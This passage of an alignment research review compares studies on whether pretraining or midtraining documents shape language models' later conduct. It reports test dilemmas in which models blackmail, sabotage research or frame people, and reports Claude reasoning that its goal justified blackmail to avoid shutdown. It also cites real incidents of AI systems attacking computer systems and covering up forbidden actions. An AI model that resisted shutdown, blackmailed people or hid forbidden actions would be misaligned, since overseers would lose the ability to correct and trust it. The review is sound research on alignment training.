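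These results conflict less with Tice and colleagues' than they first seem to. On the shared test, the documents had an effect in the same direction in both studies, but the effect disappeared on tests that Tice and colleagues did not run. A model could do well on the shared test by recognising a familiar kind of story, in which an AI must choose between obedience and its own ends, and that cue is missing when a user asks for advice on a hospital budget.

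Differences in design could still explain part of the gap. OpenAI trained its model on 340 million tokens, which it acknowledges may be too few, while Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion in their main experiment. Timing is a less convincing explanation, because Tice and colleagues got almost as good a result from 500 million tokens at the very end as from ten times as many spread throughout. The reasoning training may matter more. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning changed the models' conduct whatever documents they had trained on, and Tice and colleagues used none.

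### Actions with and without reasons

Persuasive writers give reasons, so it matters whether an example of good conduct has more effect on a model when it includes reasons. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant acted properly. Training on these only reduced the rate of misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%.

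Next, they generated the answers with added instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant acted no better than before, but its answers now discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of these answers cut misconduct to about 3%, and a set almost three times as large cut it to about 1%.

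Conversations in which the *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice produced the best results for the amount of data. Three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the reasoned dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

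Of these datasets, the advice is the closest to persuasive writing, and its effect extended beyond giving advice. A model trained only to tell people why they should not deceive an employer became less likely to blackmail one when acting on its own. It also did better on a broader set of automated tests than models trained directly on dilemmas.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reasons, however. The added instructions also changed the tone of the answers and how much they discussed ethics. Training on those answers could have taught the model to stop and consider its options, which would help whether or not it accepted any particular reason. Claude's reasoning about blackmail counts against this explanation, because its content changed as well as its amount. Before the training, Claude often reasoned at length and still concluded that its goal justified blackmail. After the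 training on advice, it reasoned that a legitimate decision to shut it down gave it no right to threaten anyone. A fairer test would add answers of the same length that reach the same decision for poor reasons, such as the risk of getting caught.

Kutasov and colleagues also used documents, which are closer to what an essayist publishes. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories narrate a character's thoughts as it makes a decision, and many are only about awkward conversations with users. A large set of both kinds of document reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted the blackmail scenario.

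Tice and colleagues had little success with fiction. Their 5,219 public-domain stories, edited to include a kindly AI (Huck has an AI companion in their *Huckleberry Finn*), had much less effect than their documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that most of a long story is plot and scenery, and concede that the other documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues' stories concentrated on an AI's decisions and the reasons for them, and their model was far more capable. Either difference could explain why their stories worked better.

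Even training on the documents about Claude did not fully carry over to the model's answers about its own views. It still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself. Someone who trained a model on essays and then asked only what "an AI assistant" believes could miss the same difference.

### Rules that nobody demonstrates

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reported that documents can shape how a model generalises from later examples. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in their own setting and then looked for its limits.

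The documents describe an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. In one set, the clerks follow a charter that shares work out fairly and never mentions cost. In another, they always want the cheapest crew. The documents also argue for these policies. In one document, an invented auditor warns that if a clerk considers anything outside the charter, nobody can later check whether the decision was lawful.

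After midtraining on one set of documents and some general instruction training, each model trained on the same 8,192 sample assignments. In every sample, the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest, so the samples did not show why the clerk chose it. When the researchers tested cases where the two policies favoured different crews, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, usually followed the policy in its midtraining documents. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the cost documents.

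The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 samples (2%) with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew contrary to the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Samples that favoured the charter changed the cost model less, and it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

In conversation, however, the charter model had hardly changed. Its answers still showed knowledge of the rules, and they expressed a preference for the rules over profit about as often as before. An experimenter who only asked for its opinion would have concluded that the effect of the documents had lasted.

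Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, but the crew assignments in the examples depended on only five. One of the other two rules excludes crews that have already made three trips that week. This time the examples openly favoured the charter. On decisions that depended on the two undemonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

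About half the charter documents contained worked examples of a clerk applying the rules. For the two missing rules, the researchers replaced these examples with the same amount of text describing the rules in general terms. The gain from the documents shrank. Baines and colleagues write that it was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma, but these figures could be either the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained.

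| Model | Gain with worked examples | Gain without them, if the factor is the share lost | Gain without them, if the factor is the share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 34 points | about 9 points | about 25 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 points | about 7 points | about 4 points |

On either reading, descriptions alone taught the models less. The true difference may be larger, because some of the general descriptions included examples. One sample memo names two crews with equal records, one with three deferrals and the other with a single deferral, and explains which must come first.

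This suggests that essayists should include specific cases in their arguments. An essay that concludes "so prayer does not heal" and applies that to a particular hospital may affect a model's answers about hospitals more than one that stops at the general conclusion. This is an extrapolation from an invented rulebook, and most of the results come from a single training run.

### Why some effects last and others fade

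Brazilek and Tidmarsh's work on animal welfare seems to contradict the finding that such effects persist. They trained one model on documents and another on questions and answers, then trained both further on unrelated instructions. The table shows how the models' ANIMA scores changed.

| Unrelated training examples | Model trained on documents | Model trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
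| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples of unrelated training, the model trained on documents about animals no longer scored higher than the model taught the same concern another way, partly because the second model's score had risen. The animal model was still 11 points ahead of the model trained on documents about urban density after a similar amount of unrelated training.

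Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from Tice and colleagues' because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them before post-training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a base model in another experiment, and ordinary instruction training greatly reduced its scores too, but reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers did not.

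A more obvious difference is the amount of text, as Tice and colleagues' main models trained on about a thousand times as many tokens of added documents. The tests also differ. Learning to answer more briefly can lower a model's ANIMA score, but it doesn't affect a choice between two options.

Some earlier research suggested that further fine-tuning tends to make a model drift back towards what it learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues checked for this by training their finished models on another 1.86 million conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them, with no drift back and no loss of what the documents had taught them.

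The author-mixture account offers a way to reconcile fading in one experiment with persistence in another. Later examples should change the assistant's character only if one character would be more likely than another to have written them. For the shipping clerks, this gives

new odds = old odds × p(example | charter clerk) / p(example | cost clerk)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the documents a model puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of a charter clerk over a cost clerk. An assignment that both clerks are equally likely to make has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose a cost clerk would choose a cheap crew against the charter 95% of the time, and a charter clerk only 5% of the time. One such example changes the odds to 19 to 9 in favour of the cost clerk. On this view, all the evidence about motive was in the 164 conflicting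 samples, which made up 2% of the total.

Real training is far less sensitive than this calculation implies, since even 164 examples did not entirely remove the charter's influence. But the same reasoning fits the other results. An AI that would accept a shutdown and one that would resist it write much the same Python, so Python exercises don't change a model's choices about shutdowns. Ordinary instruction data, however, may weaken a model's concern for animals. A plain recipe for roast chicken is weak evidence against a character who brings up animal welfare whenever it is relevant, and thousands of such answers could add up.

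It also helps explain why the documents' effect lasted through reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution kept their advantage, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which is what the documents describe. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the rewards favoured neither policy, and the documents' influence depended on the training method. When a Gemma 4 model learned by imitating sample answers, the charter documents raised its rate of charter choices by 34 points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew. The mixture equation doesn't predict this. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever strategy earns the reward, and finding the lowest price may be easier than applying seven rules.

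The problem persisted in a version that reasoned in writing before it answered. This version sometimes quoted the charter word for word and used it to narrow the choice, then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It could still recall what it had learned from the documents, but that knowledge no longer determined what it did.

Anthropic's experience since then has been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues' gains on fictional dilemmas are compatible with this, since a model can improve on every test its developers think of and still misbehave in a situation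 unlike any of those tests.

A model trained on the atheism essay would go through the same later training. A few hundred neutral answers about God might be enough to stop it from arguing for atheism, while a change in what it expects prayer to do for a patient might remain. To check, an experimenter could train a model on such essays, train one copy further on neutral conversations about religion and another only on conversations about code, and then ask both what they expect prayer to do for the patient.
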